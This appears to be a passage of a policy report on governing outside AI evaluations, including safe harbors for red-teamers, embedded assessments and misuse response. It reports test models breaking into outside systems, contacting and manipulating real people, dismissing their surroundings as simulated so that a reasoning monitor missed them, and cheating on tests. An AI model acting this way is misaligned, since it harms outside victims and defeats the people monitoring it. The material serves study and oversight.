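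Telling the developers took longer than stopping the models. According to OpenAI, AISI informed it on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI was reviewing the runs during that time, and OpenAI's model had played a small part. But the developer of a model that has just attacked outsiders may need to warn other testers before the full review is finished.

No outside evaluator was involved when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test. OpenAI had more information than any evaluator would have had, and there were several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw models communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the people on call advised that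 the run did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and restarted its cyber evaluations. The break-in followed within days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems before the two companies' teams made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later tried the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

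Putting one organization in charge is not enough, because the people who see a warning also need to understand it and have the authority to stop the test. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under these rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar rule would be useful in an evaluator's contract, because it would establish what happens while the parties are still unsure.

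### The models' part in it

In July, Anthropic described the incidents in Irregular's environment as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. By September it had changed its view, concluding that it had trusted the models' written reasoning too much. It now thought the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task.

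The September assessment does not reclassify the incidents as misuse by a person, and Anthropic still believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the assessment affects how evaluators should supervise a test. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. An evaluator that also watches network traffic has evidence that does not depend on the model's own explanation. Network traffic also revealed the models' behavior at AISI.

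The RUSI matrix would have been little help in predicting this. Its row for the test environment and its outside connections has ratings for only two risks, safety bypass and access persistence. Accidental exposure and weaponization are listed as not applicable. Hurel and colleagues chose not to cover model misbehavior, so this is more a limit of scope than an error. A new version would need a category for a model that causes harm while an honest team is using it.

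### What evaluators now agree to

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July disclosures. It has resumed them under a set of practices that, as Anthropic announced on 31 August, it has asked every organization testing those models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept. The evaluator should:

- run tests in an isolated environment without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation;
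- look for weaknesses in the environment first, partly by having the model try to escape under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task has a solution, because models that get stuck tend to look for other routes;
- state in every prompt which targets and actions the exercise allows;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity live, and end the exercise if the model leaves the agreed scope.

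Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it has reached must be part of the simulation.

These practices change the RUSI division of responsibility, which assigns every technical control to the developer. They apply when partners run cyber tests with their own software, agents or isolated environments, where the developer has little direct control. The evaluator's environment then replaces some of the safeguards that the developer has switched off. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. A developer that turns off such protections for a test can reasonably ask the evaluator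 to provide others, but the developer remains responsible for deciding whether the evaluator can do so.

For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. This is the closest the practices come to a shared decision, but they do not specify who decides if the two disagree. Their last steps are to stop the exercise and alert a human, and they set no deadline for telling the developer or a victim. OpenAI said in early August that it would review its approach to outside testing, including the rules for notification, credentials and stopping a test.

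A company like Irregular can probably afford the new duties of checking its environment before every run and monitoring thousands of runs live, but a small research group may not. Isolation can also make a test less realistic, and an evaluator that never lets a model download its own tools may underestimate what the model could do for a real attacker. After the summer's incidents, though, it is hard to defend running such tests with an open connection and no monitoring.

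The old duty to destroy data should also be reconsidered. Anthropic found the January incident because the transcripts still existed in August. If Irregular had held the only copy and deleted it as soon as the project ended, as a strict contract might require, the affected organization might never have learned who broke in. Evaluators could delete dangerous outputs early and keep network logs longer, since the logs reveal much less about the model.

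### Universities, ethics boards and employers

Hurel and colleagues give universities, ethics boards and employers no separate role, but several of the joint duties can only work if an institution performs them. The employer, not the lead researcher, usually runs background checks and closes the accounts of people who leave, and it can also discipline someone who uses the model for private work. Returning access on time matters more at a university, where students and visiting researchers come and go every year, than at a small company with stable staff.

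An institution can also provide supervision from outside the project team. AISI's response began with its security staff, who were not running the test and had no stake in finishing it. Evaluators are under pressure to get results before a model's release, and may be used to seeing models do strange things. Someone from another department is more likely to ask why data is leaving the building. But outside supervision may not stop a run. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff also looked at the activity and advised that the run could continue.

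Ethics boards are a less natural fit. They mainly protect people who take part in research, and a test against simulated computers appears to have no participants. In the AISI incident, however, a model sent messages to real people and tried to manipulate a volunteer who had never agreed to be in an experiment. A board that asked who outside the study could be affected might have questioned the open internet connection. AISI's published account mentions no such review, but it describes an earlier decision that the risk was acceptable, which the institute left in place for too long. A board could help by requiring a new decision for each new generation of models. Its members would need to understand what the models can do, and its process would need to be quick enough for tests that may last only a few days.

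An independent researcher has no institution to share duties with the developer, so the developer would have to take on most of them. The developer could host the test environment itself, issue a login that expires on a fixed date, and keep the model's safeguards on unless the work requires turning them off.

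## How can monitoring avoid penalizing legitimate research?

To test a model's safeguards, a researcher has to make the requests that the safeguards should stop. Someone studying protections against biological weapons asks about dangerous pathogens. Someone studying jailbreaks may send hundreds of slightly altered versions of one forbidden question, as a determined criminal would. Because real misuse is rare, many of a monitor's flags will be wrong. A wrongly flagged researcher with no contract or institution has little evidence to show the developer in their defense.

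### Breaking the rules to test them

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) drew partly on their own experience testing AI systems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which concerns outsiders who test publicly available models. Such people had found weaknesses in the safeguards when users wrote in less common languages, and had shown that customers could remove safeguards by fine-tuning a model through the developer's own API. Developers benefit from hearing about these flaws before somebody exploits them. But the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this work and let the developer close the researcher's account or sue.

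A blocked request does little harm to some of this research. A researcher testing whether a safeguard works learns something from a refusal, although they may not know whether a filter, the model itself or the user interface stopped the request. Losing the account is much worse, because researchers often depend on it for other projects too. A developer could therefore keep blocking dangerous answers but be slow to penalize the person who asked.

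### What is known about suspensions

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they describe one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney suspended the artist's account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also banned credit cards and email addresses. The artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is a first-hand account from one side of the dispute.

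None of this shows how often suspensions happen, and only the developers could provide better numbers. The paper's evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had scared away. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

The legal risk to researchers is also hard to measure. In the United States, a developer could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical protections. Security researchers have faced threats under both laws. In its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users' copyright infringement cost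 it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Fear of these threats can affect research even if developers rarely act on them. In the conversations that Longpre and colleagues summarize, researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some had reason to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, or to share a serious flaw only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account that anyone could close. That solved the access problem, but they learned less about the closed models that most people use.

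### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor with two voluntary parts. In security research, a safe harbor protects people who look for flaws in good faith and follow rules published in advance. The proposal extends this protection to research on any behavior that a model's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and abusive images.

In the legal part, the developer promises not to threaten or sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It treats their testing as authorized under the computer fraud law, gives up claims under the DMCA, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues, the developer says publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the developer not be the sole judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that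 judgment for themselves, so a researcher could follow every written rule and still have no protection.

A developer that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. In the technical part, the developer therefore commits to making "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that it conflicts with the company's interests, and it offers a research access program in which independent reviewers assess proposals promptly. If it restricts an account for alleged misuse, the researcher can appeal through a transparent process, and the developer reinstates anyone it penalized wrongly. This commitment is weaker than a promise never to suspend a researcher, but a developer that has to keep automated safeguards running could hardly promise more.

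Researchers have duties in return, and the protection depends on them.

| What the researcher does | Under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Gets a model to break its usage policy, to find out whether it will | Protected |
| Reports the flaw promptly and keeps the details confidential for the agreed period, usually 90 days | Protected |
| Tests a system that the developer has declared out of scope | Not protected |
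| Publishes confidential details before the agreed period ends | Not protected |
| Deliberately reads or uses other people's data | Not protected |
| Disrupts a service or harms its users | Not protected |
| Breaks the criminal law | Not protected |

A researcher who accidentally comes across someone else's data has to stop testing, report it and delete every copy. Under these rules, asking a model for exploit code to test its refusals would qualify as legitimate research, but running the code on a stranger's server would not.

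Criminal law is the largest gap in the protection, because a company cannot promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted. In some countries, knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance or pass laws on this. The US Department of Justice had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy was written for computer security, and testing whether a model will produce illegal images does not fit easily within it.

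### Could a criminal claim to be a researcher?

One objection to a safe harbor is that it would give bad actors an excuse. Someone caught after spending a week extracting malware from a model could claim they were testing its safety.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people did, which someone can judge afterward against stated rules. They borrow this argument from an earlier proposal for research on social media. A user who never reported the flaw, or who used the malware, would not qualify. Claiming to be a researcher at the start would not protect a user, so the developer could still act against malicious users.

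Whether someone reports the flaws they find to the developer is a good test in lawsuits, because a court looks back at events anyway and the researcher would have to justify their conduct with evidence such as a dated report. The test is less convincing for account suspensions, because a monitor has to act during the conversation, before anyone knows whether a report will follow. If the model has just explained how to make a nerve agent, a correct decision three weeks later comes too late. A patient criminal might also report a few minor flaws to build a record and keep the useful ones secret.

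The proposal acknowledges that it is hard to tell researchers from malicious users without significant cost to developers. It suggests either having reviewers approve researchers in advance, perhaps with a university or another outside body deciding whom to admit, or having the developer review the case after a suspension. The choice could depend on the possible damage. Testing whether a chatbot repeats racist jokes needs no approval, and a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse. Someone who needs complete answers about nerve agents, rather than just a record of whether the model refused, should get permission first.

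### How far developers have gone

Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven developers in March 2024 and found that several paid rewards for reports of security flaws and some already had safe harbors. Most of these covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. After reading an early draft of their proposal, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor, but did not make entirely clear what those terms included.

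Longpre and colleagues found evidence that suspended users could appeal at only three of the seven companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they had enforced the rules. Midjourney suspended researchers most often, despite having an appeals process. Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to decide applications for access within a set time, give reasons, and make both the criteria and the outcomes visible to other researchers. That would let outsiders notice if a company kept turning down its critics.

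Vetted users now have some of this protection, such as human review of flags in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. But a psychologist testing whether a chatbot manipulates lonely people, or an artist looking for copied images, would have no reason to join a program for security work.

One evaluator's rules suggest that not all developers offer researchers a safe harbor yet. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that tests AI models, last updated its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy allows it to withhold advance notice of a flaw from any developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a practical reason to protect researchers, because those that don't may first learn of a flaw when it becomes public.

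### When to tell the developer, and when to publish

A safe harbor requires researchers to report flaws but doesn't settle how long they should wait before publishing. A delay gives the developer time to fix a flaw that criminals could exploit. It can also let the developer postpone bad publicity about a flaw it has no plan to fix.

Transluce generally tells the developer first about a security vulnerability, meaning a clearly defined flaw that attackers could exploit soon and that has a feasible fix. This includes universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. For publicly available models, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. The usual period proposed by Longpre and colleagues is a month longer.

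For behavioral flaws, such as flattering or deceiving users, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect people. Developers can't patch a tendency to flatter the way they would patch a leaking database, and customers may want to know about it so they can choose another product. In such a case, advance notice would mostly give the company time to prepare its response.

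Transluce may also leave out instructions that would mainly help attackers. It may withhold some test prompts even from the developer, so it can later check whether the developer fixed the general problem or only the examples in the report.

Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish and implement disclosure rules of this kind. Developers have also been setting conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Both sides agree that some delay is reasonable. But Transluce's policy applies only as far as its contracts allow, and Transluce acknowledges that an agreement for privileged access may prevent it from following its own rules.

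### Monitoring the people who check your claims

Misuse monitoring gives a developer power over its critics. When a researcher tests a company's safety claims, the company can read the tests, decide that they look like misuse and close the account. Even if the company acts in good faith, the researcher can't easily tell a false positive from a reprisal, particularly if the company gives no reasons.

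Social media companies had a similar conflict of interest. Longpre and colleagues cite researchers who faced account suspensions and cease-and-desist letters after studying those platforms. AI developers have more control in one respect, because studying a closed model usually requires an account, and only the user and the developer see the model's answers, whereas anyone can look at a public post.

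Monitoring also exposes the researcher's methods. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and developers need privacy, and examines cryptographic and hardware tools that could provide it. The prompts a developer stores to detect misuse may include a researcher's unpublished test questions. If the developer trains its next model on them, the researcher might report an improvement that isn't real. Allowing only the misuse team to read the stored prompts, and only to investigate misuse, would reduce this risk, though outsiders would need a way to check that the developer followed the rule.

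Evaluators who sign a contract avoid the threat of sudden suspension but may give up some control over what they publish. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. The summary still included the unflattering result that METR had detected more cheating (exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden shortcuts) by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything, but they know from METR's note at the top that it could have.

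### OpenAI's embedded assessments

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it would bring in independent evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give such evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Their staff are studying how OpenAI's models behave, not looking for misuse by users, but the arrangement is a good test of how much freedom a developer gives the people who check its work.

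- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internals of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
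- **METR** will look for bad behavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities.
- **Transluce** will assess the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI reviews and approves each team member and provides the devices and infrastructure, though Transluce may use some of its own tools. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

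Working on OpenAI's devices protects the company's secrets, but probably also makes it easier for OpenAI to learn how Transluce runs its tests. An evaluator that wants to reuse its test questions would have to decide which ones to bring.

### Who decides what the public learns

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

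The restriction on internal models could matter a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If Transluce found such a problem in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it but, at least under this agreement, the public would not.

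*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

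Employees may be cautious in those conversations anyway. In October, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that three former employees claimed OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but an employee who has read about the case has a reason to keep an answer short.

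### What the critics say

Critics mostly complain that this is not the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Von Arx mainly worries that evaluators need such conversations to find out what they have overlooked.

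OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners, but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He considers Goodfire's role close to contract work and points to a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer.

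By early December, Apollo itself was in a public dispute with OpenAI. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the access OpenAI had initially intended to give, and that the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions during talks. Nightingale judged the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

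The two sides were still negotiating, so the final scope may be wider. But the dispute shows how much a developer can control what gets reported without editing the report. If Apollo can examine only part of one model's training, it may be unable to report on the rest.

### Why the evaluators agreed

The evaluators knew the terms were limited. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

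They accepted partly because outside evaluators had often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce sees the pilot as providing information that outside evaluators have not generally had. The two organizations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

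Both also insisted on being able to describe their restrictions. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Readers can then see any refusals and judge how much confidence a favorable report deserves, though they still won't have the evidence OpenAI withheld. For ordinary researchers, developers could similarly publish how many accounts they suspend during research, how many of those researchers appeal, and how many regain access.

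Transluce can also escalate a dispute over access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, or take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee. An independent researcher who loses an account after testing a jailbreak can at best appeal to the company that suspended the account.

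## Who does what once misuse is suspected?

The response to suspected misuse begins with a flag on an account, and any appeal comes near the end. In between, people have to decide whether to cut off the user's access before knowing what happened, then investigate and warn anyone in danger. When an approved organization uses a model through a cloud platform, at least three parties share this work, and each may be waiting for another to act.

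### The steps in order

The process starts with triage, judging what a flag probably is and how urgent it is. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) borrows three categories from cybersecurity. A true positive is a real incident, and a false positive is a false alarm. A benign positive is an alert about something real but permitted, such as an approved penetration test. Trusted-access programs probably produce many benign positives, and reviewers often can't recognize one without asking the user's institution.

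A temporary restriction limits the harm while the facts are unclear. At the same time, someone has to preserve the logs before they are due to be deleted. Investigators then work out who used the account and why. Revocation makes the restriction permanent, so it should require stronger evidence than a pause of a few hours. The remaining steps are to notify the people affected, refer possible crimes to the authorities, and repair whatever failed so that honest users can return.

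There is sometimes a reason to delay the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders may leave an attacker undisturbed to learn who they are and how to keep them out. This is harder to justify when the attacker is using the model itself, because the model keeps helping them during the delay.

The table assumes that an institution in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program uses Claude through Google Cloud, except where it names another arrangement.

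| Step | Who has the information | Who can act | Whom current terms make responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Google and Anthropic have the prompts; the institution knows what work it approved | Whoever receives the flag | Google may review flags; under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), they go to the customer |
| Temporary restriction | The same parties | The institution (one key), Google (the cloud account), Anthropic (program access) | The customer for its own credentials; Google and Anthropic have a right to suspend |
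| Preservation of logs | Google has the prompts; the institution has its login records | Whoever stores each record | Google, for up to 30 days; no stated duty to keep prompts longer for an investigation |
| Investigation | Anthropic knows about related accounts, Google about the cloud account, the institution about the person | Each party, mostly within its own records | The customer must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests |
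| Revocation | Whoever investigated | Anthropic (program), Google (cloud account), the institution (staff login) | Anthropic and Google, at their own decision |
| Notice to those affected | Google and Anthropic may know the target; the institution knows its staff | Anyone who can identify the person affected | OpenAI's customers must tell OpenAI about suspected unauthorized use; no one is named to warn a target |
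| Referral to authorities | The victim knows the damage; the others have evidence of the cause | Any of them | No one in the published program rules, though the law may require it |
| Repair and restoration | The institution knows whether it has secured the account; Anthropic knows whether its safeguards failed | Whoever imposed the restriction | No stated standard or deadline |

The terms mostly give rights to the companies and duties to the customer. According to Google Cloud, authorized employees "may assess" flagged prompts and may ask the customer to explain them. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, customers must help Anthropic verify who they are and how they use the service. A customer that refuses to answer questions therefore breaks these terms, but a company may be able to leave every flag without follow-up and still comply with them.

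The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, gives a simpler answer to who is in charge. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) has the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, with outside help where necessary. This works well for a fault in the model but is less convincing for a stolen login, because the developer may be unable to disable the login or phone its owner.

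### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote their framework when little public work covered what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. They sort the available restrictions, which they call "deployment corrections", into five classes. They were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, but the same restrictions can be used against a single dishonest user.

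| Class | Examples from the framework | A current equivalent at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block a person or group, or admit only an approved list | Withdrawing a member's program access |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Throttling an account |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, disable fine-tuning | Turning classifiers back on for an exempt user |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, block outside tools | Forbidding members to serve customers without separate approval |
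| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from everyone | Disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

A developer can combine these. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a company restores a cap on prompts for everyone except customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's filters, and the company decides against keeping the model available to approved customers because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Trusted-access programs face the same danger, since an approved list offers protection only while the accounts on it are secure.

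The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the difficult choices belong in preparation, when the developer should decide what evidence triggers which restriction, name the people who can order it, and train them. The developer also has to decide which restrictions software may impose by itself. O'Brien and colleagues favor automatic action where a person would be too slow, such as when a model is about to explain how to design a new pathogen, and human judgment where the situation is unclear.

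Someone also needs the authority to act when senior staff are unavailable. In the framework's third case, the security chief and the chief executive are asleep at 5 a.m., so the head of the security team follows the written plan and shuts the model down. O'Brien and colleagues also mention Toyota's Andon cord, which let any worker stop the production line. They leave each company to decide how to divide the authority.

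Customers also have to prepare for losing access to a model. A hospital that depends on one needs a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator. The developer's contracts should permit sudden restrictions, because a developer that has promised uninterrupted service could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

All of this depends on the developer's control over access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of which companies can access the model, how they access it and where it runs. A partner that holds the weights should have to enforce the developer's restrictions. Otherwise the developer could ban a user from its own service while the partner kept serving them.

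One proposal for cloud platforms is a playbook shared by the cloud provider and the model's developer. It would set out what each company can see and switch off, when it must inform the other, and how they make decisions. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* covers only part of this. Customers agree to let Google store and review their prompts, but the addendum does not specify when Google must alert the model's developer.

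### What developers have adopted

According to Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the company ranks newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks. One method is "jailbreak proliferation", in which a language model writes many variations of an attack and Anthropic trains a classifier on them. In Anthropic's research, this greatly reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against unfamiliar ones.

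O'Brien and colleagues would call this remediation, which means fixing the underlying cause. Containment, which limits the immediate damage, has to happen faster. Deploying a better classifier next week also does little about a stolen approved account, because the account already has reduced safeguards and the thief may not need a jailbreak.

Anthropic has several ways to contain suspected misuse short of a ban. It can turn classifiers back on for an exempt user, and it can "review, narrow, or withdraw" access to the Cyber Verification Program at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its usage policy also allows it to throttle an account or block outputs, according to *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Under the commercial terms that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic can suspend some or all of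 its services if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking the rules.

The user's side of the process is less developed. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to notify customers, starting with those whose safety depends on the model. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a member of a trusted-access program gets notice of a suspension only if the program's terms provide for it. A short delay may be sensible when a warning would help a thief, but an honest team needs to know quickly whether it lost access because of an outage or because it is suspected of misuse.

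Anthropic has also used the broadest correction, when it disabled two models for every customer after the US government's order of 12 June. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer that cannot separate one group of users from the rest may have to restrict everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and by 1 July it was restoring access to the two it had disabled (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

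### A stolen key on a Friday night

The following case is invented but uses the terms described above. A university's security researchers have Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's program. They use Claude in a single Google Cloud project to confirm reported flaws in the university's own systems. One of them accidentally publishes a file containing the key that their programs use to log in. The key will work for another five days.

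At 7 p.m. on Friday, a thief uses the key to ask Claude whether a known flaw would work against a hospital's remote-login system. The classifiers let the request through because Defense Access lets users confirm flaws. The target is the only part of the request outside the approved project, and Anthropic is better placed than Google to notice this because it has the university's application.

Automated tools flag the project at 9 p.m. Google can see that the requests come from an unfamiliar network, while Anthropic's software finds the hospital's name. Either company could dismiss its own signal as normal security work, but the two together would look alarming. The handover fails if each company waits for stronger evidence without telling the other.

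At 11 p.m. a Google reviewer reads the prompts and emails the project's contact. If the contact is a student who graduated in June, nobody answers. If the contact is the researcher and the thief has also taken over the researcher's mailbox, the thief can reply that the hospital agreed to the test. Google can suspend a customer that doesn't correct a violation within 24 hours, according to ConductAtlas's automated summary of its terms. Google's monitoring rules also allow suspension for severe abuse, but the reviewer would have to decide that this case was severe enough.

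In this version the email reaches the university's security office, where an officer starts work at 7 a.m. on Saturday and phones the researcher. The researcher was asleep all night and knows nothing about a hospital, so the officer learns that someone else was using the key, which the two companies could not establish from the prompts. The officer disables the key at 7:20, after the thief has had it for more than 12 hours. At a university with no weekend cover, the thief might have had it until 9 a.m. on Monday, a total of 62 hours. EFS would have sent the flag straight to the university, which would have saved time only if someone was there to read it.

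By 8 a.m. the officer has copied the login records and asked Google and Anthropic to preserve the prompts. A frightened administrator might instead have deleted the whole project, along with some of the evidence. Even if nobody deletes the project, Google's copies of the prompts could be gone within 30 days, before the police ask for them.

The requests start again at 9 a.m. The thief had used the first key to create a second key, which the officer missed. The officer switches off Defense Access for the project and looks for every credential created since Friday evening.

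At noon, nobody has called the hospital. Google and Anthropic have transcripts that name it, and the university knows the test was unauthorized, so each could reasonably expect another to call. Anthropic's published program rules do not assign the call to anyone. The university should make it, because it can explain what happened and does not need to know whether the attack succeeded. The hospital can then check its systems and decide with the university who contacts the police.

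On Monday the university shows that it has replaced the keys and asks to resume work. If Google and Anthropic have both imposed restrictions, each has to lift its own. The researcher may regain access to the cloud project on Tuesday but find that Claude still refuses the same requests, and there may be no single person to ask why.

### One key or the whole university

The university, Google and Anthropic could each have chosen a restriction of a different size.

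| Restriction | Who can impose it | What it leaves open | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | The university | Any other key the thief has created | Programs that share the key |
| Defense Access in one project | The university or Anthropic | Ordinary use of Claude with a working key | The rest of the security team |
| The university's place in the program | Anthropic | Ordinary use of Claude with a working key | Every approved user at the university |
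| The university's Google Cloud services | Google | Accounts outside Google Cloud | Potentially thousands of people who had nothing to do with the project |

A narrower restriction can be more effective than a broader one. If Anthropic removed the university from the program but nobody disabled the stolen key, the thief would lose the reduced safeguards but could keep using the ordinary service at the university's expense. Disabling the key would end both kinds of access, provided the thief had no other key.

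The university should therefore restrict the leaked key first and widen the restriction if the activity continues. Cutting off the whole institution makes sense if the thief controls an administrator's account, or if nobody at the university responds during the attack. It would be a poor first response to one leaked key, especially if the university's hospital relied on the same cloud services.

Narrow restrictions also require preparation. Anthropic advises members to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. A university that puts all its researchers in one project with a shared key cannot remove one person without interrupting everyone.

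Anthropic's figures on appeals are a reason to plan for mistaken bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of the number of appeals. That 3% is not an error rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers can repeat the original mistake. The figures cover all kinds of accounts and don't list approved users separately.

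### What developers tell one another

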